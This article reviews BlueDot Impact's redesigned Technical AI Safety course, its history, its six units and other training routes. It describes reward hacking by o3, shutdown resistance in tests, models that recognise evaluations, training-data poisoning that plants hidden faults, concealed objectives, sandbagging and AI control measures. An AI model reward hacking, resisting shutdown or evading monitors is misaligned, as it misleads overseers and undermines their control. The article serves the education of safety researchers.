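# BlueDot Impact's 2025 Technical AI Safety course: the redesign and what newcomers should learn first

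## From the AI Alignment course to the 2025 redesign

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit based in London, with an office in San Francisco. Since 2022 it has run free online courses for people who might work on the risks of advanced AI or of pandemics. Participants read for two or three hours a week and then meet by video for two hours in a cohort, a group of about eight who do the same reading. A facilitator who knows the field leads the discussion. The final version of BlueDot's first technical course, AI Alignment, had eight units of study and four of project work. In 2025 BlueDot replaced it with a shorter course, Technical AI Safety, which has six units and takes 30 hours. By November 2026 BlueDot had trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses, according to its *Technical AI Safety* course page.

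Both technical courses draw on the same body of research. Its central problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to aim at what people intend rather than at something that merely looked similar during training. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and scalable oversight covers methods of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Evaluations test what an AI system can do and what it tends to do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a neural network's internals how it produces its outputs. AI control covers safeguards meant to keep a system from causing harm even if it is misaligned.

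### From a reading group to twelve units

The course began as an attempt to fix a reading group that was not working. In *How educational courses help build fields*, one of BlueDot's co-founders recalls running a casual group in Cambridge on technical AI safety papers. Newcomers could not follow and did not come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same concepts. The usual advice for beginners in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers. Reading the forum left beginners to sort seminal posts from half-baked ones on their own, while talking to researchers took up the researchers' time and put off anyone afraid of asking a basic question. A fellow co-founder, Dewi Erwan, worked out an introductory curriculum with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge. When the pandemic ruled out a larger course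 in person, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people applied to the second round.

Some researchers objected to this because they thought serious people would find and read the source material anyway, as they themselves had. Others worried that a course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would inspire more people to build it than to make it safe.

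Ngo set out the syllabus for the January to March 2022 round in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*. EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran the programme at the time, and its latest cohort had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Roughly the first half of the eight weeks covered arguments about what AGI might be, how it might acquire bad goals, and how those goals might lead to catastrophe. Participants learned to distinguish outer alignment, the problem of writing down a reward that captures what one wants, from inner alignment, the problem that a system trained on the right reward may still learn to pursue something else. The second half covered proposed solutions, including learning from human feedback, breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check, interpretability, and the mathematical study of how agents relate to their environment, now usually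 called agent foundations. The last week of reading was on AI governance, and a project followed.

The same team ran the February to April 2023 round under the BlueDot name. The announcement, *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, offered eight weeks of reading and a four-week project. According to a participant's notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, agent foundations had by then become an alternative to the governance week. The course later dropped that topic. BlueDot Impact's final version began with one unit on the future of AI and one on what alignment is. Units on RLHF, scalable oversight, robustness and control, interpretability, and technical governance followed, then one on how to contribute. The last four units were for the project.

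### What went wrong in 2024, and what did not

BlueDot Impact revised the course between its March and June 2024 rounds and published its reasons. It removed "week 0", an introduction to machine learning, and moved the essential parts into week 1. Week 0 had no discussion session of its own and fell in the same week as the icebreaker, so participants confused the two. BlueDot also added a session on robustness, unlearning and control. Robustness means resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Both were active research areas missing from the course, while control had fit poorly in the governance week. Finally, BlueDot stopped reshuffling cohorts before the project phase. Reshuffling was meant to group people with similar projects, but it broke up groups that had met for eight weeks.

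Adam Jones, BlueDot's technical AI specialist, wrote its course reviews. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) shows little sign that the syllabus was failing. Core readings averaged 4.35 out of 5 over 6,118 ratings. Very low scores came in about equal numbers from people who found a reading too easy and people who found it too hard, and Jones concluded that the course did not need to be split by technical skill. The trouble was in the project phase. Attendance fell from 74% of participants at the last study session to 54% at the first project session and 39% at the last. Only 36% submitted a project, though this was about twice the share a year earlier. Facilitators thought many of the suggested projects were too ambitious for beginners.

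In the next round, the share of participants submitting a project rose to 50%, and judges rated 56% of submissions as high quality, up from 42% (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). Attendance at the last study session fell to 67%, which Jones tentatively attributed to the extra week. Interpretability had the highest-rated readings but also drew the most complaints, because several participants could not follow the material. Ratings were lowest for the unit on what alignment is, and some facilitators felt that the course did not make its concern with catastrophic risk clear enough. Participants found AI control the least relevant part of its new session. Jones was considering dropping it because nothing later in the course built on it, good readings were scarce, and people could easily learn it afterwards.

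By then Jones had proposed a larger change in BlueDot Impact's *Modular AI Safety courses proposal*, which BlueDot Impact dates to 16 September 2024. The proposal criticises how the courses were structured. Participants waited up to three months to start, then spent four weeks on an icebreaker and introductory material, four on the core subject and five on a project. The length put people off applying and made it more likely that other events in their lives would interrupt the course. Those who took both the alignment and the governance course found that almost two-thirds of the second repeated the first. Some people already working in AI safety stayed away because they did not want to do another project.

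Jones proposed splitting the course into three parts: an initial self-paced introduction to transformative AI that anyone could take at any time, a smaller core course, and a separate project course. Jones called the benefits of separating the project "highly speculative" and saw a risk that fewer people would go on to do one.

BlueDot soon ran something close to the middle piece of this plan. Dewi Erwan's *Fast-track your path to technical AI safety research* (2024) advertised 20 places on a five-day version of the alignment course, to run from 9 to 13 December. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* required about 15 hours, with two hours of study and a 90-minute discussion each day. Applicants needed the separate introductory course or its equivalent, and the fast-track had no project phase. Each place cost BlueDot roughly £600. The final round began on 24 February 2025.

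### The 2025 portfolio post

BlueDot Impact publicly explained why it was rebuilding in a post about its whole range of courses. The post must date from 2025, since in it BlueDot places the announcement of o3, an OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering, in "last December" and promises new courses for late 2025. BlueDot wrote that o3's results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning had surprised even experts, and that progress was not going to slow down. Its staff reviewed their courses and judged them not comprehensive enough for what was coming. They then interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety and read the published work on strategy.

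The interviews covered how soon dangerous systems might arrive, what it would take to keep them under control and how fast their capabilities would spread to bad actors. They also covered whether AI would favour attack or defence, and how much evidence governments would want before acting. The answers differed. People most afraid of bad actors leaned towards central government control of training and deployment, while those most afraid of concentrated power preferred to decentralise training and make society more resilient to the consequences.

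BlueDot accommodated this disagreement by adopting defence in depth, the approach used in nuclear reactors and aviation of stacking independent safeguards so that when one fails, another can still stop the harm. BlueDot sorted most AI safety work into five layers.

| Layer | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop rogue or hostile actors from building unacceptably dangerous systems | Controls on computing power, regulation, treaties |
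| Detect | Find out what a system can do before it causes harm | Capability evaluations, interpretability, model audits |
| Constrain | Keep a system with dangerous capabilities under control | Alignment and control techniques, robustness |
| Withstand | Make society resilient to AI-enabled threats | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, crisis response |
| Adapt | Manage the wider social change so that many people prosper | Economic policy reform, new forms of governance |

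BlueDot planned three levels of courses. The first was a two-hour introduction, Future of AI. The second consisted of four parallel foundational courses: AGI Strategy, AI Governance, Defensive Engineering and Technical AI Safety. Specialists whom BlueDot had not yet hired would shape the third, advanced level. BlueDot described the technical course as one for machine-learning engineers and tied it to "at least" the detect and constrain layers, while governance applied to all five layers.

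Even BlueDot has not used the layers consistently. One version of its *AGI Strategy* has a unit on defence in depth with three layers (prevent, constrain and withstand). Another version, apparently a later one, replaces that unit with one on strategies for the transition to AGI.

The new technical course was running by the end of 2025. A participant's page on *Technical AI Safety*, headed 2025, records that they completed the six-week version. BlueDot Impact (2026) then published work from a January 2026 Project Sprint, the separate project course that follows the technical course. It is less clear who designed the new syllabus. In the portfolio post, BlueDot promised to hire domain experts to design and run each track, but neither the post nor the course page credits anyone with the technical track. Jones had left for Anthropic by then. At some point BlueDot advertised on *The Effective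 Altruism Opportunities Board* for a program lead to run the course.

In the same year, the foundation Good Ventures listed a grant to BlueDot of $25,649,888 over three years for general support, recommended by Open Philanthropy. The previous award, listed in *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024), was $2,468,511 over two years, so the annual sum rose about sevenfold. BlueDot's stated purpose also changed, from running courses to help people increase the impact of their careers in 2024 to building the workforce needed to navigate transformative AI safely in 2025. The new grant meant BlueDot could afford to expand its portfolio, but because it was for general support, it is not evidence that the funder had endorsed any particular syllabus.

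### Does faster progress call for this curriculum?

Judging by their titles, none of the pages in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) or the posts it published between April and November 2026 explains the technical redesign. Readers have to infer the reasoning from the portfolio post and the course itself, and the post leaves much unexplained about how its premise led to the syllabus.

Jones had proposed much of the new structure three months before OpenAI announced o3, the event that supposedly prompted the redesign. The proposal was for a general introduction, then a short technical course, with the project as a separate course. Jones's reasons were waiting times, repetition and dropouts, and they would hold even if AI progress had stalled.

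The criticism that the courses were not comprehensive enough also applies more to the portfolio than to the technical course. AI Alignment already had units on RLHF, scalable oversight, robustness and control, interpretability, and ways to measure and reduce the risks of deploying models. These cover most of what BlueDot lists under "detect" and "constrain". The main gaps in the older courses were the economics of the transition and defensive engineering. The technical course itself shrank from eight units of study to six.

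Faster progress does seem to support some changes of emphasis. If dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, research that needs decades to mature is less valuable, and newcomers should spend less time on it. A commenter on the co-founder's essay defended the removal of agent foundations on these grounds, adding that most beginners would get little from a week on it. Faster progress also strengthens the case for teaching AI control. If capable systems arrive before anyone knows how to align them, safeguards that do not assume alignment become more important. The May 2026 version of BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* has a whole unit on minimising harm from systems that may misbehave. Faster progress is a plausible reason for promoting this topic, which Jones had thought of dropping in October 2024, though BlueDot did not explicitly give that reason in the portfolio post.

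Defence in depth is the more direct argument for teaching several techniques side by side, since BlueDot's premise is that nobody knows which safeguards will hold. The argument depends heavily on the safeguards being independent. If detection and constraint each miss one dangerous action in ten and their failures are unrelated, one action in a hundred gets past both. If the same weakness defeats both, as many as one in ten can get through. For example, a model that recognises when people are testing it could pass an evaluation for dangerous behaviour and also look safe in trials of the measures meant to contain it. Students therefore need more than a list of layers; they need to learn what each technique does and how the techniques can fail together.

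Other course designers have responded differently to the same progress in AI. The eight-week reading group in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) covers capability trends and AGI forecasts but still gives outer alignment and inner alignment a session each. Ngo's 2022 syllabus also taught them as distinct problems. BlueDot's May 2026 version has no unit under either name. The speed of AI progress doesn't settle which approach serves beginners better, because that depends on how much theory they need before the techniques make sense.

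## What the six units teach and how they differ from the old course

BlueDot Impact lists twelve units for the final version of the old course. The new course keeps most of their subjects but changes how much time each one gets. The fullest outline of the new course, in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, dates from spring 2026 and gives times for every unit except the first. BlueDot edits its courses while they run, as it told participants in *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024), so a reading list can go out of date within weeks.

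| Old unit (core reading time) | Nearest match in 2026 (core reading time) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI and the years ahead | Mostly the separate AGI Strategy course | Left the technical course |
| 2. What is AI alignment? (2 h 10 min) | Unit 1, The technical challenge with AI (1 h 50 min) | Reward hacking in, older conceptual essays out |
| 3. RLHF (2 h 20 min) | Part of Unit 2, Training safer models (35 min) | Main research papers out of the core |
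| 4. Scalable oversight (1 h 40 min) | Part of Unit 2 (25 min) | Debate now optional |
| 5. Robustness, unlearning and control (1 h 40 min) | First part of Unit 5, Minimising harm (50 min) | Unlearning out, filters in |
| 6. Mechanistic interpretability (2 h) | Unit 4, Understanding AI (1 h 35 min) | Circuits out, probes and audits in |
| 7. Technical governance (1 h 20 min) | Unit 3, Detecting danger (40 min, plus one company's documents) | Evaluations kept, computing power and watermarking out |
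| 8. Contributing to AI safety | Unit 6, Start contributing | Ends in a one-page plan |
| 9–12. Project | Separate Project Sprint | Left the course |

Core reading for the old Units 2 to 7 added up to 11 hours 10 minutes. The new Units 1 to 5 have 7 hours 20 minutes, plus up to an hour on one company's safety documents. These totals are rough because BlueDot's time estimates vary. In January 2026 BlueDot allowed 15 minutes for three readings on RLHF, while another version of the unit allows 35 minutes for the same three.

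### Unit 1: The technical challenge with AI

The first unit covers why it is hard to build AI safely. BlueDot Impact allows 1 hour 50 minutes for its six core readings. The introductory reading, by Jones, ties alignment to the intentions of a system's creators.

The main argument comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, which BlueDot kept from the old course. Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please the child, and some are waiting for a chance to take the company. All of them behave well in the interview, which is all the child can judge. Developers are in a similar position, because training can directly reward what a model does but not why it does it.

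The newer readings supply evidence from real systems. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, the testing organisation METR describes models that earn high scores without doing the task. When asked to write a faster program, OpenAI's o3 found and returned the answer that the scoring code had already computed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also new, covers harm that can arise when many AI systems interact, even if each does what its owner wants.

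Several conceptual essays left the core to make room. The old *Unit 2* assigned *Four Background Claims*, which briefly argues that AI will likely surpass people and won't be beneficial by default, and *More Is Different for AI*, which explains why larger systems may behave differently from smaller ones. Participants now spend more time on what current models do wrong than they used to, and less on why later ones might be worse. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which makes part of that case, is optional here but core reading in *Unit 3* of AGI Strategy. Anyone who skips AGI Strategy may find the course's concern with catastrophe even less clear than some facilitators did in 2024.

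The new course also gives less space to the distinction between outer and inner alignment. In 2023 BlueDot Impact spent two units on it, one on reward misspecification and one on goal misgeneralisation. The published notes of Danilo Canivel, a participant, now list it among the Unit 1 topics. Canivel's exercises for that unit covered core alignment concepts, identifying threats and analysing ways a system could fail.

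### Unit 2: Training safer models

Unit 2 covers whether training can make AI safe and takes 3 hours 25 minutes, more than any other unit with a listed time. It begins with 35 minutes of reading on training data, a topic that had no unit in the old course. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from a model's training data before training began. The resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, and their other abilities did not suffer. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so filtering needs to be combined with other safeguards. Another reading reports that a small and roughly constant number of planted documents can give a model a hidden fault, whatever the model's size. Developers had tended to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would be much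 harder for a large model.

This material partly replaces the old readings on unlearning, which acts only after a model has learned the dangerous material.

RLHF comes next. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers the second one scores highly. *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* is a video about an accident at OpenAI, where a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had given sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. BlueDot Impact follows the video with a short technical explanation and a piece on RLHF's problems.

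BlueDot Impact's old *Unit 3* also assigned two long research papers. The new course drops the one on RLHF's fundamental limitations and makes the other optional. The optional paper introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. The new reading list is probably enough for someone who wants to know what RLHF is and why it falls short, but anyone hoping to improve the method would need to read the papers.

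The redesign cut more from scalable oversight. In 2023 it had two units, one on breaking tasks into parts and one on adversarial techniques such as debate, where two AI systems argue and a person judges. The old course's *Unit 4* combined the two. The new course has a 25-minute core list on "more safety techniques", and only one of its three readings is specifically about oversight. *Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks* explains that people who cannot judge an answer may reward a system for misleading them or agreeing with them. Debate is now optional, and so is weak-to-strong generalisation, which tests whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor.

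This cut is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's reason for rebuilding the course. If AI is improving faster than experts expected, people will also become unable to check its work sooner, and scalable oversight is the research on that problem. The unit still leaves about an hour for exercises after the 25 minutes of reading, and Canivel's exercises covered oversight techniques and the trade-offs of safety training.

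### Unit 3: Detecting danger

The first part of Unit 3 is titled "Evaluations: AI can, but will it?" A model may be able to do something harmful but never do it, so tests of ability and tests of inclination can give different results. The unit takes 2 hours 40 minutes, including one hour on a single company.

*We need a Science of Evals*, by the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that evaluation methods are too immature for the decisions that depend on them. For example, small changes to a prompt can alter a score, and a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out an ability the model has. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argues that testing a model just before release can be too late, because the developer may already be using it internally or thieves may have stolen it.

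The most instructive reading in Unit 3 of BlueDot Impact's course may be the one on shutdown resistance. In earlier tests, models had interfered with attempts to switch them off, which looked like self-preservation. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions making clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. Newcomers learn from this that an alarming result can have an ordinary explanation, and how to test for one.

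BlueDot Impact's old *Unit 7* covered evaluations and policy together. It included the Apollo essay alongside readings on computing power and on watermarks for AI-generated content, two subjects that are not in the new core. The new unit adds practice with companies' own documents, and participants choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. By the end of April 2026, the Anthropic option consisted of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found.

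Reading one company's policy gives a partial picture. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) finds that the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI policies have a similar structure but different secondary concerns. Anthropic's is persuasion, Google DeepMind's is deceptive alignment, and OpenAI's include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The companies are also assessing themselves in these documents. The old unit offered *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* as optional reading, but the Anthropic option has no equivalent. The best corrective is AI Lab Watch, an outside assessment of the companies, which BlueDot Impact puts before the four options. Canivel's exercises were to design an evaluation and to analyse Anthropic's policy.

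### Unit 4: Understanding AI

Interpretability kept its own unit and most of its reading time, but its content changed more than any other subject's. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as turning a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. BlueDot Impact's old *Unit 6* taught beginners how one might do that.

Its central text was *Zoom In*, by Chris Olah and colleagues. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* sets out two claims from that paper: a network's basic units are features, which correspond to directions in the space of its internal activity, and weights connect features into circuits. In an image-recognition network, Olah's team found a car detector that drew on earlier detectors for windows and wheels and responded to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. A researcher can read this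 pattern from the weights and then test it.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons, which is called superposition. The old course's readings on monosemanticity explained how researchers separate these features. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first network's activity from a few entries in a very large dictionary, hoping that each entry will represent one thing.

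The new unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, takes 2 hours 35 minutes and begins with 35 minutes on "How does AI think?" It includes two introductions and an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind and no longer expects it to yield a deep and reliable reading of a model's thoughts. The last reading, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argues that systems this complex resist bottom-up explanation and that researchers should study them at a higher level. The old unit also had a critique among its core readings, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which is now optional.

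The larger change is in the next hour of reading, where BlueDot Impact turns to methods that someone could use without a full account of the network. The simplest is a probe. To find out whether a model registers that a statement is false, a researcher runs many labelled statements through it and records the list of numbers, *h*, that represents its activity at one layer. The researcher then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

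P(false) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the formula also works on new statements, the layer contains information about falsehood. Canivel built probes of this kind on a model small enough for a single graphics card. Another participant, who took the course in 2025, studied Apollo's probes for deception, whose scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

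An accurate probe can still mislead, as Canivel found in a later project on whether models pick up a company's identity. In the first phase, probes on all 42 layers of a model could identify which company its instructions had named, but so could a simple count of the words in the text, so the probes had found nothing deeper than the wording. In the second phase, Canivel trained models on business documents and left the company out of the instructions. One probe was right every time and the word count failed completely, so the model did represent the company internally. But pushing the model's activity along the probe's direction, at seven different strengths, did not change its behaviour, so this information was not what drove its answers.

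Other readings cover chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. MIT AI Alignment calls this "promising but fragile" in its own syllabus, because the written reasoning may not match what the model is computing, and further training could make the two diverge. The next reading is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed.

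Someone who finishes the new unit can build a basic detector and knows what a serious audit involves, which is useful preparation for a job in monitoring or testing. But they miss the theory that would help them tell why a detector works, or notice that it is detecting the wrong thing. For example, sparse autoencoders were among the tools that the successful teams used in the audit, but the core readings that explained them are now optional.

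Lack of time does not fully explain the change. A shorter BlueDot alignment course allowed 1 hour 40 minutes for interpretability, about as much as the new one, and still used it for *Zoom In* and monosemanticity. In 2023, BlueDot Impact already expected participants to be able to explain how probes work, as well as how researchers find circuits. The new course brought back probes but dropped finding circuits.

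### Unit 5: Minimising harm

Unit 5 takes 2 hours 40 minutes and starts from the assumption that earlier safeguards may have failed. Its first readings introduce AI control, which relies on measures such as monitoring, restricted access and human review. The old Unit 5 covered control in a research paper at the end of a list about adversarial attacks and unlearning. The new unit instead has a video and an introductory article, followed by two readings on filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. One describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In Anthropic's automated tests, these filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by about 24%.

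The next part is titled "Building defences", but its four readings are all about threats: AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. According to the reading on coups, seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, but AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. An earlier version of AGI Strategy covered the same four threats, so participants who took both courses at that time studied them twice.

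Participants design defences in a 50-minute exercise called "Break the kill chain". A kill chain is the sequence of steps that must all succeed for a harm to occur. The method comes from military planning and cybersecurity, and is attractive because a defender can prevent the harm by blocking just one step.

Canivel and the 2025 participant both chose gradual disempowerment. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Club* summarises this as humanity losing control through thousands of individually reasonable decisions, as AI displaces human work and thought from the systems that govern people's lives. Canivel divided the process into seven phases and identified five technical capabilities it would require. A simplified five-stage version shows how the exercise works.

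| Stage | What happens | Possible choke point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI does a wide range of jobs more cheaply than people | Fund tools that work with people instead of replacing them |
| 2 | Firms and public bodies hand over tasks, and later decisions | Require a person with real power to refuse |
| 3 | States depend less on income from people's work | Give people a share in what AI earns |
| 4 | Strikes, votes and refusals to serve lose their force | Keep people in posts that governments cannot do without |
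| 5 | People can no longer reverse the handover | Maintain and rehearse ways of running things without AI |

Canivel treated autonomous weapons as the key element and designed the Unit 5 defence against them. This corresponds to stage 4, presumably because a government that does not need soldiers has less need for consent. Canivel's Unit 6 defence is more technical and fits stage 2. One AI agent does the work while a second oversees it, and probes monitor the models' internal activity for a steady drift towards leaving people out of decisions. If they detect it, the system alerts someone or adjusts the model's activity to correct it.

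The design makes good use of Unit 4, but it has two weaknesses. Probes need access to a model's internals, which a regulator or customer may not have. And the firms in this scenario have reasons to remove people, so a firm could see the warning and carry on.

Kill chains also suit gradual disempowerment poorly. If every stage is necessary, the probability of completing the whole chain is the product of each stage's probability given that the earlier stages have succeeded, so halving any one of these halves the total. But there may be several ways to complete a stage. Suppose three independent routes could each complete stage 2 with probability ½. The stage then succeeds with probability 1 − (½)³ = ⅞. Closing one route lowers this to ¾, which reduces the probability of the whole chain by only a seventh. Kill chains work better for a single planned attack, where there is an attacker to stop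 and the steps are easier to identify.

The exercise is still useful for getting participants to say what they would measure. Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* includes a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Claude. The study found patterns of users' autonomy being undermined and signs that the potential for this was growing. Its evidence is about individuals, so it doesn't show whether institutions are losing control in the same way.

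### Unit 6: Start contributing

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, the last in the course, takes 2 hours 50 minutes and asks participants to decide what to do next. It has 35 minutes of reading on choosing a focus. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports what research leaders look for when they hire, and another reading shows software engineers how to make a first contribution in under a week. In the spring 2026 version, participants then spend an hour on a one-page plan before getting links to jobs and fellowships. Canivel's exercises were to choose an intervention and work out how to tell whether it had succeeded.

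### Changes since launch

The order of the middle units differs between versions of the course. In January 2026 BlueDot Impact had Detecting danger third and Understanding AI fourth, as in the spring outline. Another outline, of uncertain date, reverses them, adds a part called "Monitoring AI in the wild" and offers three companies to study instead of four, omitting Google DeepMind. The 2025 participant and Canivel both list evaluations before interpretability. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* mentions interpretability first, but only in a one-sentence summary of the units. The reversed order could therefore belong to an early version or to one later than spring 2026.

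The dates on archived pages do not settle such questions, because BlueDot leaves old pages online. A copy of the final unit archived in June 2026 still has the "Make a plan" part from the January outline, although a copy archived in May already has the one-page plan in its place.

In late November 2026 BlueDot Impact still listed the same length and main subjects for the technical course, and it had not announced a change to the course in any blog post title since April. But by September 2026 it had replaced the four threats in its AGI Strategy course with loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, so gradual disempowerment no longer has its own part there.

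## What to learn first: the order BlueDot chose and the alternatives

The Technical AI Safety course is one part of a longer route that BlueDot recommends to newcomers. It has six units, which participants can take at one a day or one a week. Each unit follows BlueDot's usual pattern of two to three hours of preparation and a two-hour discussion, so the advertised total of 30 hours is the upper end.

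The entry requirements are light. BlueDot Impact expects participants to know roughly how developers train and fine-tune language models, that AI progress depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and that neural networks learn by gradient descent. In gradient descent, a program measures how badly the network does on its training task and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce that error. If θ stands for the weights and *L*(θ) for the error, each step replaces θ with

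θ − η∇*L*(θ),

where ∇*L*(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. After many steps the network is good at whatever *L* measures, which may not be what its developers wanted. Participants only need the general idea. BlueDot doesn't ask for any coding, and it considers a two-hour self-paced course, AI Foundations, enough preparation.

### The recommended sequence

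BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy before the technical course but does not require it. AGI Strategy covers what drives AI progress, what harm could follow, who controls development and what people could do about it. BlueDot says most people start there, and it wants participants to leave with a view on which threats matter most.

| Stage | Hours | What BlueDot asks for |
|---|---|---|
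| Self-paced introduction | 2 | Nothing |
| AGI Strategy | 25 | Signs that the applicant is already acting on the problem; no technical background |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 | Basic knowledge of how language models learn |
| Project Sprint | 30 | Comfort with coding, or a written project instead |

The total is about 87 hours, though BlueDot's pages differ on some details. BlueDot's course summary gives 30 hours for the sprint, while the sprint's own page lists 25 hours of project work plus a one-hour check-in each week. The January 2026 sprint lasted five weeks, so five check-ins would account for the difference. The summary calls the two-hour introduction The Future of AI, and it is unclear whether this has replaced AI Foundations or exists alongside it.

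At the part-time pace, the three longer courses take about 16 weeks, compared with 12 for the old course. But people can now stop after any of them, or finish the first two in 11 days.

BlueDot Impact (2026) reported in April that it was rejecting more than half of applications to AGI Strategy, the first cohort course. It looks for people who are already applying for jobs, building things or writing. If applicants have not yet thought seriously about the risks, it sends them to The Future of AI. The reading is free online, so people BlueDot turns down can still do it, but without a cohort or facilitator.

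### Projects become a separate course

BlueDot's main structural choice was to take project work out of the technical course, where it had filled the last four units and attendance had fallen sharply. Project work now has its own program, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, with separate entry requirements. Applicants should be comfortable coding, either from a job or from a few finished projects, because mentors help them choose and refine an idea but do not teach programming. Graduates of the technical course get priority, but others can apply if they show equivalent knowledge.

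The outline of BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* has five steps: pick a project, test the idea, revise it based on the results, write it up, and present it. Participants report progress every week to an expert and about eight peers. The best projects go on to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Demo Day*, which starts with talks of two or three minutes, followed by questions in small groups.

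BlueDot keeps the projects small. Its guide for software engineers, which is on the sprint's reading list, suggests fixing a few open issues in a tool that safety researchers use, reproducing one published finding with a small change, or repairing a paper's code so that other people can run it. BlueDot recommends spending at least one full day on the write-up, which would be about a third of a 25-hour project. One reader of the guide pointed out that finding a paper of the right difficulty could take up much of the time.

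Ivan Wiryadi's January 2026 project shows what is possible at this scale. Other researchers had trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations from a model's internal activity. Wiryadi translated their test data into Indonesian and ran the probes on it without retraining them. On one model, the average score fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, where 0.5 is chance. Scores fell far more, by 6% to 13%, when the probes moved from the artificial conversations used in training to realistic ones. Wiryadi concluded that this second drop was the more pressing problem for anyone who wanted to use the probes.

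Participants can apply for money to run their experiments. Early in 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offered $50 to $100 for a first test and up to $500 after promising results, but nothing for participants' time. By April, BlueDot had made 77 grants through its wider scheme, worth just over $50,000, or about $650 each. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* now lists 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. Grants can be as large as $20,000 and can cover living costs. An application takes about 15 minutes and a decision about five days. However, more than 20 countries, including India and China, are excluded because BlueDot cannot send money there, so many newcomers cannot use the scheme.

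### What BlueDot states and what it implies

Together, these courses imply that newcomers should start with strategic context, then survey problems and methods, then do a small project, and then specialise. BlueDot explicitly recommends taking AGI Strategy before the technical course and the technical course before the sprint. Placing specialisation last is an inference, and it fits imperfectly because participants already choose a focus in Unit 6, before any sprint, and BlueDot presents the sprint as one of several next steps, alongside fellowships and jobs.

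BlueDot says it puts context first because people get more from the technical material if they know how it fits into the wider effort, but it doesn't compare participants who took AGI Strategy with those who skipped it. A stronger reason, which BlueDot leaves implicit, is that the right technique depends on the threat, so someone worried about stolen models should spend their first months on different work from someone worried about deceptive ones.

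BlueDot has since put more resources into context. In BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, 24 people spent four days in Berkeley in 2026 reading primary sources, debating assigned positions, and drafting career memos. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises an eight-week, full-time fellowship in San Francisco in early 2027 for people who are new to the field or know only one part of it.

### Engineering first

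Other programmes start by teaching people to build and train models. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week bootcamp in London. It begins with an optional week on neural networks, then spends a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and ends with a week of projects. The interpretability week covers superposition, sparse autoencoders and finding circuits, all of which BlueDot removed from its core reading.

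The best argument for this order is that people who can build a system rely less on what others tell them about it. At the end of the summer 2026 round, participants rated their confidence in building an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, at 7.6 out of 10, up from 2.9. Their confidence with evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3. These are self-assessments with no comparison group, but the gains are large. Participants also estimated that they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the material alone.

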